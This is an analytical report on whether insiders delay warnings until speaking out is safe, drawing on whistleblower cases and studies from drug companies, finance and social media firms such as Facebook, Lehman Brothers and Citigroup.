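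Some company scientists wanted to talk. Lenzer (2005), in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, describes a researcher at a major drug company who passed on information for about a year but feared career ruin and insisted on anonymity. *Why PLoS Sponsored a Roundtable of Medical Whistleblowers* (2005) names Graham as one of four whistleblowers who attended a private meeting in Washington in May 2005. The company researcher took part anonymously by phone.

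### Gurkirpal Singh, John Buse and the protection of a university post

Academics who work with drug companies fall between insiders and outsiders. They may see data early and earn fees, but the company can't fire them.

Singh, the Stanford researcher, had been a paid speaker for Merck. Prakash (2005), in *Documents Suggest Merck Tried to Censor Vioxx Critics*, reports that Singh gave 40 talks in seven months for up to $2,500 each. When the VIGOR results emerged in 2000, he repeatedly asked Merck for the numbers of heart attacks and strokes. The company put him off, and by June he was raising the problem in his lectures. He added a slide of a figure hiding under a blanket to represent the missing data.

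Merck cancelled many of Singh's talks. At least 23 of its executives discussed what to do about him, although one of them passed on a colleague's view that "his information is scientifically accurate". Singh testified that Merck warned him of serious consequences and that a senior vice-president, Louis Sherwood, called several of Singh's superiors at Stanford. The university complained to Merck's chief executive, and the threats stopped at once.

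Singh spoke out within months and lost income from Merck as a result. By that summer Pfizer was paying him to promote Celebrex, so he had a financial reason to criticise Vioxx as well as a scientific one.

John Buse had less help from his university. He was a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina and had consulted for SmithKline Beecham, which became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000. In 1999 he looked at the data the company had shown the FDA on its new diabetes drug, Avandia, and saw signs of heart problems. He said so at two scientific meetings by that June, so his disclosure delay was a few months at most.

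The Senate Finance Committee's *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2007) uses company emails to reconstruct what happened next. Under the heading "Avandia Renegade", executives discussed complaining to Buse's university and to the bodies that accredited his teaching. One noted that the company did too little work at North Carolina "to make any threats". The head of research, Tachi Yamada, raised the option of suing Buse and telephoned Fred Sparling, whom the report calls Buse's department chairman. Buse's chairman told him that executives thought he was "for sale" because he took speaking fees from Takeda, which sold a rival drug. Buse also heard what he took to be threats of a lawsuit.

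Buse wrote to Yamada, "Please call off the dogs", and signed a letter that the company had prepared to clarify his remarks. Executives called the letter his retraction. One of them discussed Buse's caveats about his own data with financial analysts, who agreed to remove a question about Avandia's heart risks from their assessment.

Buse stopped raising his concern in public but did not drop it. In March 2000 he wrote to the FDA's commissioner that Avandia might harm the heart. GSK obtained a copy within weeks, and an executive drafted a letter accusing Buse of making unsubstantiated allegations. Three months after writing to the FDA, Buse asked the company to help sponsor a medical education programme. By 2002 its staff were considering him as an investigator on another trial. University researchers who need trials and sponsors can't easily cut ties with a large drug company permanently.

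In October 2005 he told the cardiologist Steven Nissen privately that he was embarrassed "to have caved in several years ago". He said his data were less detailed than Nissen's data on a similar drug, and that he had decided the fight "was not worth it". Fear and the limits of his data both seem to have kept him quiet.

Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski, neither of whom worked for GSK, published an analysis in 2007 that linked Avandia to heart attacks. It pooled 42 trials and found a 43% increase in risk, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *GlaxoSmithKline Tried to Silence the Scientist Who Exposed the Dangers*. Buse first described the company's pressure in public after the analysis was published, at a congressional hearing. GSK initially called the allegation of intimidation "absolutely false", then conceded that it could perhaps have handled him better. The size of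 the risk remained in dispute. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a re-analysis of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks.

Tenure and a university salary kept both men employed, but companies could still call their superiors. The outcome then depended on whether the superior defended them or passed on the threat. *Caveat Medicus*, a study of 14 clinicians who published reports of serious harm from cancer-related drugs and devices, found that manufacturers mostly reacted badly. Fellow academics were generally supportive or neutral, and FDA staff were supportive in only two instances.

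| Scientist | Position when concern formed | Concern formed | Internal voice | First disclosure outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scolnick | Head of research, Merck | By March 2000 | Emails, 2000–01 | None voluntary; testimony, 2005 |
| Graham | Drug-safety scientist, FDA | November 2000 | By August 2004 | Conference, August 2004 |
| Singh | Stanford researcher, paid by Merck | Early 2000 | Requests for data, 2000 | Lectures, by June 2000 |
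| Buse | University professor, former company consultant | 1999 | Letter to Yamada, June 1999 | Scientific meetings, by June 1999 |

### Sales staff and marketing fraud

Most known whistleblowers at drug companies are non-scientists who reported illegal sales or pricing practices rather than medical risks. In the United States, they can use the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for cheating the government and keep a share of what the government recovers.

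In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) studied 17 such cases that drug companies had settled between 2001 and 2009. They identified 42 whistleblowers and interviewed 26, of whom 22 had worked for the company they reported. Nine were executives or middle managers, and the other 13 held lower positions and had little rank to protect them. Still, companies employ far more sales representatives than managers, so managers were probably overrepresented, as executives were in Beri and Baker's sample.

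For 16 of the 22, a career change had also brought the misconduct to their attention. Ten had just joined the company and six had just been promoted. This is close to the opposite of a warning at the end of a career, although the study does not report their ages and a new hire may be late in their career. Recent arrivals may be shocked by practices their colleagues have got used to, and they have less invested in the company. They are also seeing how things work for the first time.

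David Franklin is the best-known example. He joined Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, in April 1996 as a medical liaison, a scientifically trained employee who talks to doctors about the company's products. He left after about four months and sued in August, alleging that the company was promoting its epilepsy drug Neurontin for uses the FDA had not approved. Warner-Lambert's $430 million settlement in 2004 is one of the 17 that Kesselheim and colleagues examined.

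Of the 22 insiders, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally. One complained to the head of department and then to the chief executive. Twelve said managers dismissed their complaints and told them to follow instructions, and four said managers assured them the practice was legal. Eighteen reported pressure afterwards. Some got worse sales territories or the silent treatment, and others received threats or offers of money. Five lost their jobs, and five said companies had blacklisted them.

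At least eight whistleblowers described the financial consequences as devastating, and one lost two homes and his retirement savings. The cases took an average of nearly five years. All 26 whistleblowers eventually received money. The median was $3 million after tax and legal fees, and the range was $100,000 to $42 million. But only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry, and most whistleblowers thought the payment was small for the time and damage involved. One said she would have been worth a lot more if she had stayed and taken stock options.

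All 26 said the reward had not motivated them, and only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. The researchers warn that people may give the answer that sounds best. They also interviewed only whistleblowers whose cases succeeded, which leaves out those who lost and colleagues who kept quiet. Several interviewees thought their colleagues had stayed silent because they could not risk their jobs. This fits the strong claim, but the researchers did not ask the colleagues themselves.

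We can learn little about scientists from this evidence. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, by the same three researchers, examined 41 complaints about marketing for unapproved uses. None of the 55 people who brought the complaints was a company research scientist. Thirty-nine were sales representatives, 11 were sales or accounting managers and five were outside doctors.

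The two kinds of concern overlap. Seven of the 26 interviewees gave public safety or the welfare of others as a motive, and one had autopsy reports and an email from the chief medical officer confirming a side effect. But a sales representative who receives an illegal instruction knows what happened and can take it to a lawyer. Scolnick and Morrison had a disagreement about how to read a trial, and it was not obvious that anyone had broken a law. Merck paid $650 million in 2008 in a whistleblower case that involved Vioxx, but the allegations were about unpaid rebates and payments to doctors, not heart attacks.

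## Finance: fraud reports, forecasters and retired bankers

Kesselheim and colleagues could interview only drug-industry whistleblowers whose lawsuits had succeeded. Researchers studying corporate fraud can partly avoid this problem by starting with the frauds and then finding out who exposed each one. Stock analysts and some others in finance also publish forecasts throughout their careers, so researchers can check whether these forecasters disagree with their peers more readily as they become established.

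### Who exposed fraud at large companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009) began with 2,171 class actions that shareholders brought against US companies between 1996 and 2004. Dyck, Morse and Zingales kept the 501 that involved domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or that concerned the conduct of outsiders such as underwriters. After reading the rest, they removed 14 more in which the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would prove wrong. The remaining 216 cases include Enron and WorldCom. Almost all the companies settled without admitting anything, so strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.

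For each case, the researchers read roughly 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. Sometimes it was not the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous for warning about Enron's accounts, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which had reported the problem first.

Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees revealed 26, or 17%, more than any other group. Short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 22. Stock analysts revealed 21, auditors 16 and the Securities and Exchange Commission 10. The employees' true share may be higher, because some journalists and short-sellers may have had secret tips from staff.

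Dyck and colleagues looked more closely at 27 employee cases and found that the whistleblower had stayed unnamed in ten, or 37%. (They report 45% in their introduction, but the cases they list work out to 37%.) Some of the ten were groups, such as unionised maintenance workers at the airline America West, rather than individuals in hiding. In 14 of the 17 named cases, or 82%, the employee reported being dismissed, resigning under pressure or being left with a much reduced job.

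The 82% covers very different experiences. Carl Vogel, the newly appointed chief executive of ICG, forced the company to reveal its misconduct, resigned, and was running another company within a year. Weston Smith, a vice-president at HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence for his part in the fraud. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, couldn't find another job and had to leave his home town. Someone also broke into his house. Beatty had tried to make money from what he knew by offering it to a short-seller, a lawyer and a newspaper.

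The study gives no ages, but it lists the jobs of 13 of the named whistleblowers, eight of whom were executives or senior finance staff. As with the executives in Beri and Baker's sample, this is probably more because they had access to information than because they were secure. Rewards also made a difference. In healthcare, where informants can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries.

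Dyck and colleagues warn that they could not observe "the dog that did not bark". Their data leave out people who stayed silent because they expected speaking up to harm them too much, so the average harm from speaking up is probably greater than these cases suggest. The data also leave out frauds that nobody caught and those that an internal complaint stopped early. But the researchers point out that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. In most of the 152 cases, then, some employees probably knew and somebody else exposed the fraud first. Farone's testimony implies the same silence among tobacco scientists. The study doesn't show how many of the silent employees in its fraud cases had complained to a manager.

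### The career-concerns argument

The analysts who exposed fraud were mostly well established. Dyck and colleagues compared 20 of them with 397 others who covered the same companies. Half of the 20 were "All-Stars" in Institutional Investor magazine's annual ranking, versus 9.8% of the others. Sixty percent worked at top-tier investment banks, versus 38% of the others.

The researchers suggest two possible explanations: stars can annoy a company without much harm to themselves, and nobody listens to an analyst who isn't a star. Their method makes it hard to choose between them. They credited whoever set off the scandal, and share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around that moment. A junior analyst who wrote the same thing a year earlier without moving prices would not have counted.

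The economic theory of career concerns supports the first explanation. Employers can't observe a forecaster's ability directly, so they infer it from results. Suppose that good forecasters' bold predictions turn out wrong 30% of the time, and poor forecasters' 60% of the time. If an employer thinks a new recruit is equally likely to be good or poor, one failed bold prediction lowers the chance that the recruit is good from 50% to 33%. If the employer was already 95% sure that a veteran was good, the same failure lowers that figure only to about 90%. A young forecaster therefore loses more from a bold mistake. Making the same mistake as everyone else does less damage, because the employer can blame events that nobody foresaw.

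The theory can also predict boldness among the young. A newcomer with no reputation might gamble on an eye-catching prediction, become known after a lucky guess, and then turn conservative to protect that reputation. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the economist Owen Lamont considered both patterns before testing them against data.

Inexperienced stock analysts are more cautious than experienced ones. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) related analysts' forecasts of company earnings to whether they later lost their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. In line with these risks, they stayed closer to the consensus and revised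 their forecasts more often. They were also less likely to issue timely forecasts, which is the closest measure of disclosure delay in this data.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer. Experienced analysts may be bolder because their jobs are more secure or because they are better at forecasting. Pandes (2013) offers another explanation, that experienced analysts are more overconfident than beginners, especially about companies whose prospects are hard to judge. A forecast's distance from the consensus doesn't show which explanation is right. Someone who warns late in their career could also be secure, skilled or overconfident.

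Research on economic forecasters gave a similar result at first. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont used the predictions for unemployment, national output and consumer prices that Business Week collected at the end of each year. The data covered 1971 to 1992 and included 118 economists and 15 statistical models. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and significantly less accurate. Lamont concluded that reputation was affecting what they published. The decline in accuracy suggests that the established economists were not revealing better judgements they had kept to themselves when young.

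Tom Stark, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, repeated the test on the bank's own survey in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He thought a difference in how the two surveys worked could explain the conflicting results. One important difference is that the Philadelphia survey doesn't publish forecasters' names beside their predictions, while Business Week did. Forecasters have little reason to herd or show off when nobody can connect them with their forecasts. If anonymity is the reason, age changes what people gain or lose by being seen to be bold, rather than making them bold in itself.

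### How a forecast differs from a warning

Forecasters are good subjects for research because they have to publish forecasts. A young analyst who is worried about a company must either say so or publish a forecast that hides the worry, and researchers can compare that forecast with everyone else's. An engineer or accountant with the same worry can stay silent, leaving researchers no record to study.

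Bold forecasts include optimistic ones, which employers treat differently from warnings. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to make better career moves, even allowing for accuracy. For analysts covering shares that their own firm had underwritten (helped to sell), accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more. These analysts are the closest to insiders, since their employer made money from the product they were judging. Studies that measure only distance from the consensus therefore probably understate how much saying something unwelcome can hurt a career.

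Being right also protects forecasters in a way it doesn't protect insiders. Earnings come out within months, and a bold analyst whose prediction comes true looks clever. DeNoble was right that rats would press a lever for nicotine, but Philip Morris closed his laboratory anyway. Career-concerns theory is about employers who want to know who is good at the job, and it explains much less about an employer who knows a warning is correct and wants to suppress it.

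The forecaster studies therefore support only part of the strong claim. They suggest that people early in their careers hide disagreement when their names are attached to it and they could lose their jobs over a mistake. The studies don't test whether people hide knowledge of harm, or whether they would break a contract to reveal it.

### Stock options for ordinary employees

Companies can also give employees a financial reason to keep quiet. A stock option lets an employee buy shares at a price set in advance, so it is valuable only if the share price ends up higher. When a company inflates its share price with false accounts, an employee who exposes the fraud may make their own options worthless.

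In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether companies use options this way. Their sample contained 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies, according to the trade magazine CFO, and covered 1996 to 2011, according to Fortune (2017). They looked at options for rank-and-file employees, not top executives. Between the start of the misreporting and its discovery, the companies granted these employees options averaging 2.49% of all company shares, compared with 1.62% at comparable companies. Fortune reported a smaller increase, of 14%, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the comparison.

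The misreporting companies also granted rank-and-file employees more stock options in the years they misreported than in the years they reported honestly. Those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Call and colleagues read this as consistent with managers wanting to discourage reports.

The study does not prove that the options bought silence. In a discussion published alongside it, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". A company whose share price is rising on false profits may grant more options because it is hiring, or because options look like a cheap way to pay people, without its managers ever thinking about whistleblowers.

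The options might also have encouraged the misconduct. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, companies did more to manage their earnings. They did this mainly through business decisions, such as when to spend money, and less through accounting entries. Employees who helped to meet a target in this way could have reported little without implicating themselves. Motivated reasoning may also lead an employee with valuable options to sincerely see nothing wrong. None of these explanations requires a worried employee to decide to keep quiet for the money.

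Dyck and colleagues also tested the opposite theory, held by some economists, that employees with a stake in a company watch over it as shareholders do. They looked separately at companies where average option holdings were in the top quarter, above $6,699 per employee. Treating those employees as investors did not improve their account of who exposes fraud.

The option study still matters for the strong claim because it concerns ordinary staff. If shares discourage reporting, the effect should appear well before anyone becomes rich or senior, and it should weaken once employees have sold. Nobody has yet shown that reports increase after employees sell. Showing this would require matching each employee's vesting dates with the dates of their complaints.

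### Matthew Lee at Lehman Brothers

Matthew Lee had worked at the investment bank Lehman Brothers for about 14 years when he sent senior managers a letter on 16 May 2008 alleging breaches of the bank's code of ethics. He was a senior vice-president who oversaw the accounting for its global balance sheet. He wrote, among other things, that the books contained tens of billions of dollars of unsubstantiated balances. Lee lost his job within weeks, and Lehman presented his departure as part of wider layoffs. The bank collapsed that September.

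The best source for what happened is a March 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy. It made public a technique called Repo 105. Banks often borrow cash for a few days by handing over securities and promising to buy them back, and they normally record the cash as a debt. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash and recorded a sale instead. Just before the end of each quarter, it used the cash to pay off other debts, and a few days into the next quarter it borrowed again to buy the securities back. By mid-2008, this removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet that investors saw.

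Lee's letter did not mention Repo 105, but he raised it in June when Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, interviewed him about the letter. The auditors met the board's audit committee the next day and did not tell it what Lee had said about Repo 105. Ernst & Young stood by its work. Auditors have a reason to be cautious about exposing a client's fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the 16 auditors who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% when someone else had exposed the fraud.

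Lee raised his concern in a letter while he still had a salary to lose. The letter dates his internal complaint, but he may have been worried earlier. Lehman had used Repo 105 since 2001 and Lee worked on the balance sheet, so he may have known about it for years. He could have kept quiet about a long-held concern until 2008, or he could have grown concerned gradually, as Lehman's use of the technique rose sharply in the firm's last year.

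People who outranked Lee also had misgivings. Martin Kelly, the global financial controller, told Valukas that the transactions had no substance beyond shrinking the balance sheet and that he had warned two successive finance chiefs about them. In April 2008 Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, called Repo 105 "another drug" in an email. None of the three men told the public before the bank failed. Outsiders learned about Lee's letter almost two years after he wrote it, and he would not appear on any list of whistleblowers if the board had acted on it.

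### Sandy Weill and John Reed after Citigroup

Sandy Weill and John Reed created Citigroup in 1998 by merging Weill's insurance and brokerage company, Travelers, with Reed's bank, Citicorp. The merger combined ordinary banking with trading, underwriting and insurance. Depression-era laws, chiefly the Glass-Steagall Act, had kept these businesses largely separate. Congress removed the main barriers in 1999, as both men had urged. Reed left in 2000 after losing a power struggle with Weill, who stepped down as chief executive in 2003 and as chairman in 2006. By the end of 2008, the government had invested $45 billion in Citigroup to keep it from failing.

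Reed criticised the merger first. In April 2008, aged 69, he told the Financial Times that it had been a mistake. In the autumn of 2009 he wrote to the New York Times in favour of separating deposit-taking banks from trading, and apologised in an interview with Bloomberg for his part in creating Citigroup. In July 2012 Weill, then 79, surprised his interviewers on CNBC by saying that the big banks should split off their investment banking.

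| Banker | Position when speaking publicly | Concern formed | Internal voice | First disclosure outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Former employee | By May 2008 | Letter, May 2008 | Auditor, June 2008; public in March 2010 |
| Reed | Retired chief executive, 69 | By April 2008 | Unknown | Newspaper interview, April 2008 |
| Weill | Retired chief executive, 79 | Probably 2010–12 | Unknown | Television interview, July 2012 |

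Weill and Reed superficially fit Farrell's description, but both waited years longer than they needed to if they were waiting until it was safe to speak. They made fortunes from a business model, left, and denounced it after that had become respectable. Reed was rich and had lost his job by 2000, and he had a rival to embarrass, but he didn't criticize the model until eight years later. Weill was rich long before he gave up the chairmanship, and he waited another six years after that to criticize it.

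Late evidence better explains when Reed spoke out. Citigroup reported enormous mortgage losses around the end of 2007, and he called the merger a mistake a few months later. He called for breaking up the model only after the wider crisis. His defeat by Weill may have made him more willing to condemn the merger, but it can't explain the timing.

Weill is harder to explain this way, because he had seen the same crisis by the end of 2008 and took almost four more years to respond. When a New York Times reporter visited his office for a profile published in January 2010, a large wooden plaque on the wall showed his portrait and the words "The Shatterer of Glass-Steagall", which suggests that he still believed in the model then. In the 2012 interview he maintained that the model had been right for its time, so he never claimed to have been worried earlier. This could be a convenient way to avoid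 blame, but it is consistent with his displaying the plaque.

Motivated reasoning explains Weill's delay better than a withheld concern does. The argument against the model was available from the start, since Senator Byron Dorgan warned during the 1999 debate that Congress would regret the repeal within ten years. Money alone doesn't explain the delay. Citigroup's shares had fallen by more than 90% by March 2009, so whatever Weill still held was worth far less, yet the plaque was still there in January 2010. He also had a motive to defend his life's work, which the fall in the share price would not have removed.

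Neither man disclosed anything about Citigroup that wasn't already public. The bank's structure had been known since 1998, and many economists had called for breaking up the biggest banks before Weill did. His interview made news because of who he was. Lee was almost unknown outside Lehman, but he had information that investors could have used in May 2008.

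## Social media: founders, designers and data staff

Weill and Reed came to regret a bank whose structure anyone could see. The founders of a social network know something less visible, which is what they wanted its design to do to users. Two early Facebook executives talked about this in November 2017, years after leaving the company and with fortunes behind them. By then a designer at Google had been raising similar concerns for more than four years, and several Facebook employees with much less money than the founders later went public too. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

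### Sean Parker and Chamath Palihapitiya

Sean Parker became Facebook's first president in 2004 and left in 2005. Twelve years later, as a 38-year-old billionaire, he said at a cancer research event that Facebook's builders had asked themselves how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible, according to Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*. He said likes and comments exploited a weakness in human psychology by giving users "a little dopamine hit" that kept them posting. He added that he, Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram's Kevin Systrom had "understood this consciously. And we did it anyway."

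Parker may have known about the technique years before he recognized the harm. His words, taken literally, were an admission that he had stayed silent for twelve years, but he also said he didn't know if he had really understood the consequences, which came once the network had a billion or two billion users. His chronology is also doubtful, because Facebook added its like button in 2009 and Systrom launched Instagram in 2010, years after Parker had left Facebook. He may have been attributing later ideas to 2004, but it is hard to tell without a memo from the time.

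Palihapitiya ran user growth at Facebook, where he worked from 2007 to 2011, and then became a venture capitalist. He told an audience at Stanford's business school that he felt "tremendous guilt" (Meyer, 2017, *Facebook Is ‘Ripping Apart’ Society, Former Executive Warns*). He said that in the "deep, deep recesses of our minds" he and his colleagues had sort of known that something bad could happen, even though they acted as if it probably wouldn't. This sounds more like motivated reasoning than a concern he had fully formed and withheld, though hindsight could produce the same memory.

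Facebook replied that Palihapitiya had left six years earlier and that it had been a very different company when he worked there. Within days he wrote that he believed Facebook was a force for good in the world.

Both men spoke within two weeks of congressional hearings on Russia's use of social media in the 2016 election. Facebook's shares had been trading since May 2012, so both had had years to sell, and neither spoke as soon as his money was safe. This timing fits the part of the strong claim about waiting for public opinion to turn. It also fits the late-evidence explanation, because the election had given many people a new reason to worry about Facebook.

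### Tristan Harris at Google

Harris joined Google in 2011, when it bought his start-up. In February 2013, while still in his twenties, he sent colleagues a long slide presentation called *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*. In it, he argued that a small number of designers at companies such as Google, Apple and Facebook were shaping how millions of people spent their attention, and that the designers had an enormous responsibility to do it well.

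The slides spread through the company. Google did not punish Harris. It gave him a job thinking about the ethics of design, but he has said that little changed in the products. He gave a public talk on the subject in December 2014, while he still worked there, and left a year later to campaign full-time. In April 2017 he explained on 60 Minutes how apps hook their users.

Parker's warning partly repeated one that Harris, a much more junior insider, had given his colleagues more than four years earlier. Both men said that designers exploit psychological weaknesses to hold people's attention. Parker also admitted that some founders had done this on purpose.

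Harris had money from selling a company, but he also had a salary to lose and a career ahead of him. His case also shows that an early internal complaint can be welcomed and still achieve very little.

### Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen

Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook for nearly three years. She looked for fake accounts and fake engagement, and in 2018 found that they were inflating the apparent popularity of the president of Honduras. She reported this, and Facebook took almost a year to remove the network. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Facebook Whistleblower* says in an introduction to her interview with Harris that managers sometimes helped her and sometimes did nothing. She said she had joined "intending to change it from the inside".

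Facebook fired Zhang in the autumn of 2020. On her last day, she posted a 7,800-word memo on its internal forum describing how governments used the platform to mislead their own citizens, according to *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021). BuzzFeed News obtained the memo and reported on it that September. Zhang had turned down $64,000 in severance because taking it meant signing a non-disparagement agreement. She also put the memo on her personal website. By her account, reported by Business Insider, Facebook asked her to take it down, she refused, and the whole site went offline.

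Zhang complained internally for about two years, then gave the press detailed interviews under her own name within about seven months of leaving. Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities.

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on misinformation. She has said she took the job partly because she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories, so she was worried about the technology before she joined. She began to distrust the company in December 2020, when it broke up her team. She was in touch with a Wall Street Journal reporter that month, and copied thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021.

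The newspaper began publishing the documents in September. Haugen gave her name on 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later, aged 37. She spoke under her own name only about ten months after losing faith in Facebook, and had begun collecting the evidence while she still worked there.

She was not under financial pressure, though. That October she told the New York Times that she was fine for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. She had financial security as defined here, but nothing like a founder's fortune. Her case supports a weaker version of the strong claim, that savings make it easier to speak. It would support the idea that people wait until they are rich only if her savings had crossed some threshold in late 2020, and she has given a different reason for acting then.

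### Sarah Wynn-Williams: six years under contract

Wynn-Williams joined Facebook in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025, more than seven years after the company fired her. Her lawsuit against Meta, filed in June 2026, gives the fullest account of the delay. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) dates her concern about Myanmar to 2014, when a false post about Muslims led to deadly riots and Facebook's moderators had no Burmese speaker available to assess it.

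She says she spent more than two years trying to hire someone to deal with the problem, until her supervisor told her in May 2017 to "move on and get over it". She also says she objected to the company's plans to enter China, and that executives refused her request for an independent audit of advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers.

Her reasons for staying resemble Wigand's at Brown & Williamson. She had two young children, medical complications from childbirth and health insurance through her job. Her immigration status also depended on Facebook, and much of her pay was in shares that she would lose by leaving. When Facebook dismissed her in August 2017, she lost 13,167 unvested shares. They were worth a little over $2 million then and, according to the lawsuit, are worth about $8 million today.

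She no longer had those shares, so they can't explain her silence afterwards. The severance agreement she signed two weeks later is a more likely explanation. It barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its products and its staff. She says she signed under duress, to keep her health cover and the right to claim back more than $300,000 in expenses. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

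Wynn-Williams says she decided to speak because Meta had publicly promised not to enforce such terms. In 2018 it stopped forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration, and in 2022 it told shareholders that it did not use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff discussing workplace conduct. She sent a 78-page report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in April 2024. Her legal case depends partly on having relied on those promises, so she has a reason to stress them, and they don't explain why she waited two years after 2022. Federal rules also already barred companies from using contracts to stop people reporting to the SEC, although someone in her position might not have wanted to rely on those rules.

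Meta's spokesman said the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation had found the allegations she made at the time misleading and unfounded. Those allegations included sexual harassment by her supervisor, whom the company cleared. Meta called the book "divorced from reality" in a statement quoted in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026).

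On 12 March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and criticising Meta, whether or not her criticism was true. She had not taken part in the hearing, and says Meta sent the notice to a defunct email address. The arbitrator had no power over her publisher, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. She testified to the Senate that April despite the order.

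Meta is seeking $50,000 for each violation of the agreement. In May 2026 she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival, and Meta asked for sanctions over that too. The order still prevented her from discussing her time at Facebook when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*.

She argued in the lecture that people working on AI face the same problem (OpenAI's exit agreements contained similar terms until 2024). She said the industry "has learned to buy silence by contract", while outsiders rely on insiders for warnings.

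Zhang refused $64,000 and was giving interviews within months, while Wynn-Williams took a much larger sum and waited more than six years. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and Wynn-Williams had children and medical needs that made refusing harder. But the contrast suggests that the terms on which people leave can matter more than how long ago they left.

### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Baig joined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in 2021 and says he was its head of security. In a lawsuit filed in September 2025, he alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace. He says he began raising security problems with managers soon after he arrived, wrote to Zuckerberg in 2024, and reported the company to the SEC that November. Meta dismissed him in February 2025.

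A WhatsApp spokesman called the lawsuit a "familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance makes distorted claims. Meta also said that the Labor Department had rejected the plaintiff's earlier retaliation complaint. That decision was about why he lost his job and did not address whether the data was secure.

If Baig's account is right, he complained internally for about three years and went to a regulator while still employed. Like Zhang, he doesn't seem to have waited until it was safe to speak.

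| Person | Position when first speaking outside | Concern formed | Internal voice | First disclosure outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker | Former president, billionaire | Unclear; design aims possibly known by 2005 | Unknown | Event, November 2017 |
| Palihapitiya | Former vice-president, investor | Vague unease, 2007–11 | Unknown | Stanford talk, November 2017 |
| Harris | Google designer | By February 2013 | Slides, February 2013 | Public talk, December 2014 |
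| Zhang | Dismissed data scientist | 2018 | Reports, 2018–20 | Leaked memo, September 2020 |
| Haugen | Product manager | Before 2019; about the company, by December 2020 | Little documented | Reporter, from December 2020 |
| Wynn-Williams | Former policy director | 2014–17 | By 2017, probably earlier | SEC, April 2024 |
| Baig | WhatsApp security manager | 2021 | From 2021 or 2022 | SEC, November 2024 |

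### Rank against documents

Parker's rank clearly helped him get attention. His remarks made international news within a day, even though he offered no documents and was supposed to be talking about cancer. But rank didn't guarantee attention. Palihapitiya spoke two days after Parker, and his comments went largely unnoticed until The Verge found them a month later, as SiliconANGLE's *Social media is ripping apart society, says former Facebook executive* (2017) noted.

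Facebook dismissed critics from both ends of its hierarchy. It said Palihapitiya had left too long ago to know the current company. After Haugen testified, it said she had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody and never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Her documents answered this objection because readers could see what Facebook's own researchers had written and did not have to trust her judgement or seniority.

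The best evidence that documents could have an effect without a famous name behind them is that Facebook responded to Haugen's before she was publicly known. In mid-September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to internal slides, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. (Facebook said the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.) On 27 September, six days before Haugen revealed her identity, the company paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Nothing comparable followed the founders' remarks in 2017.

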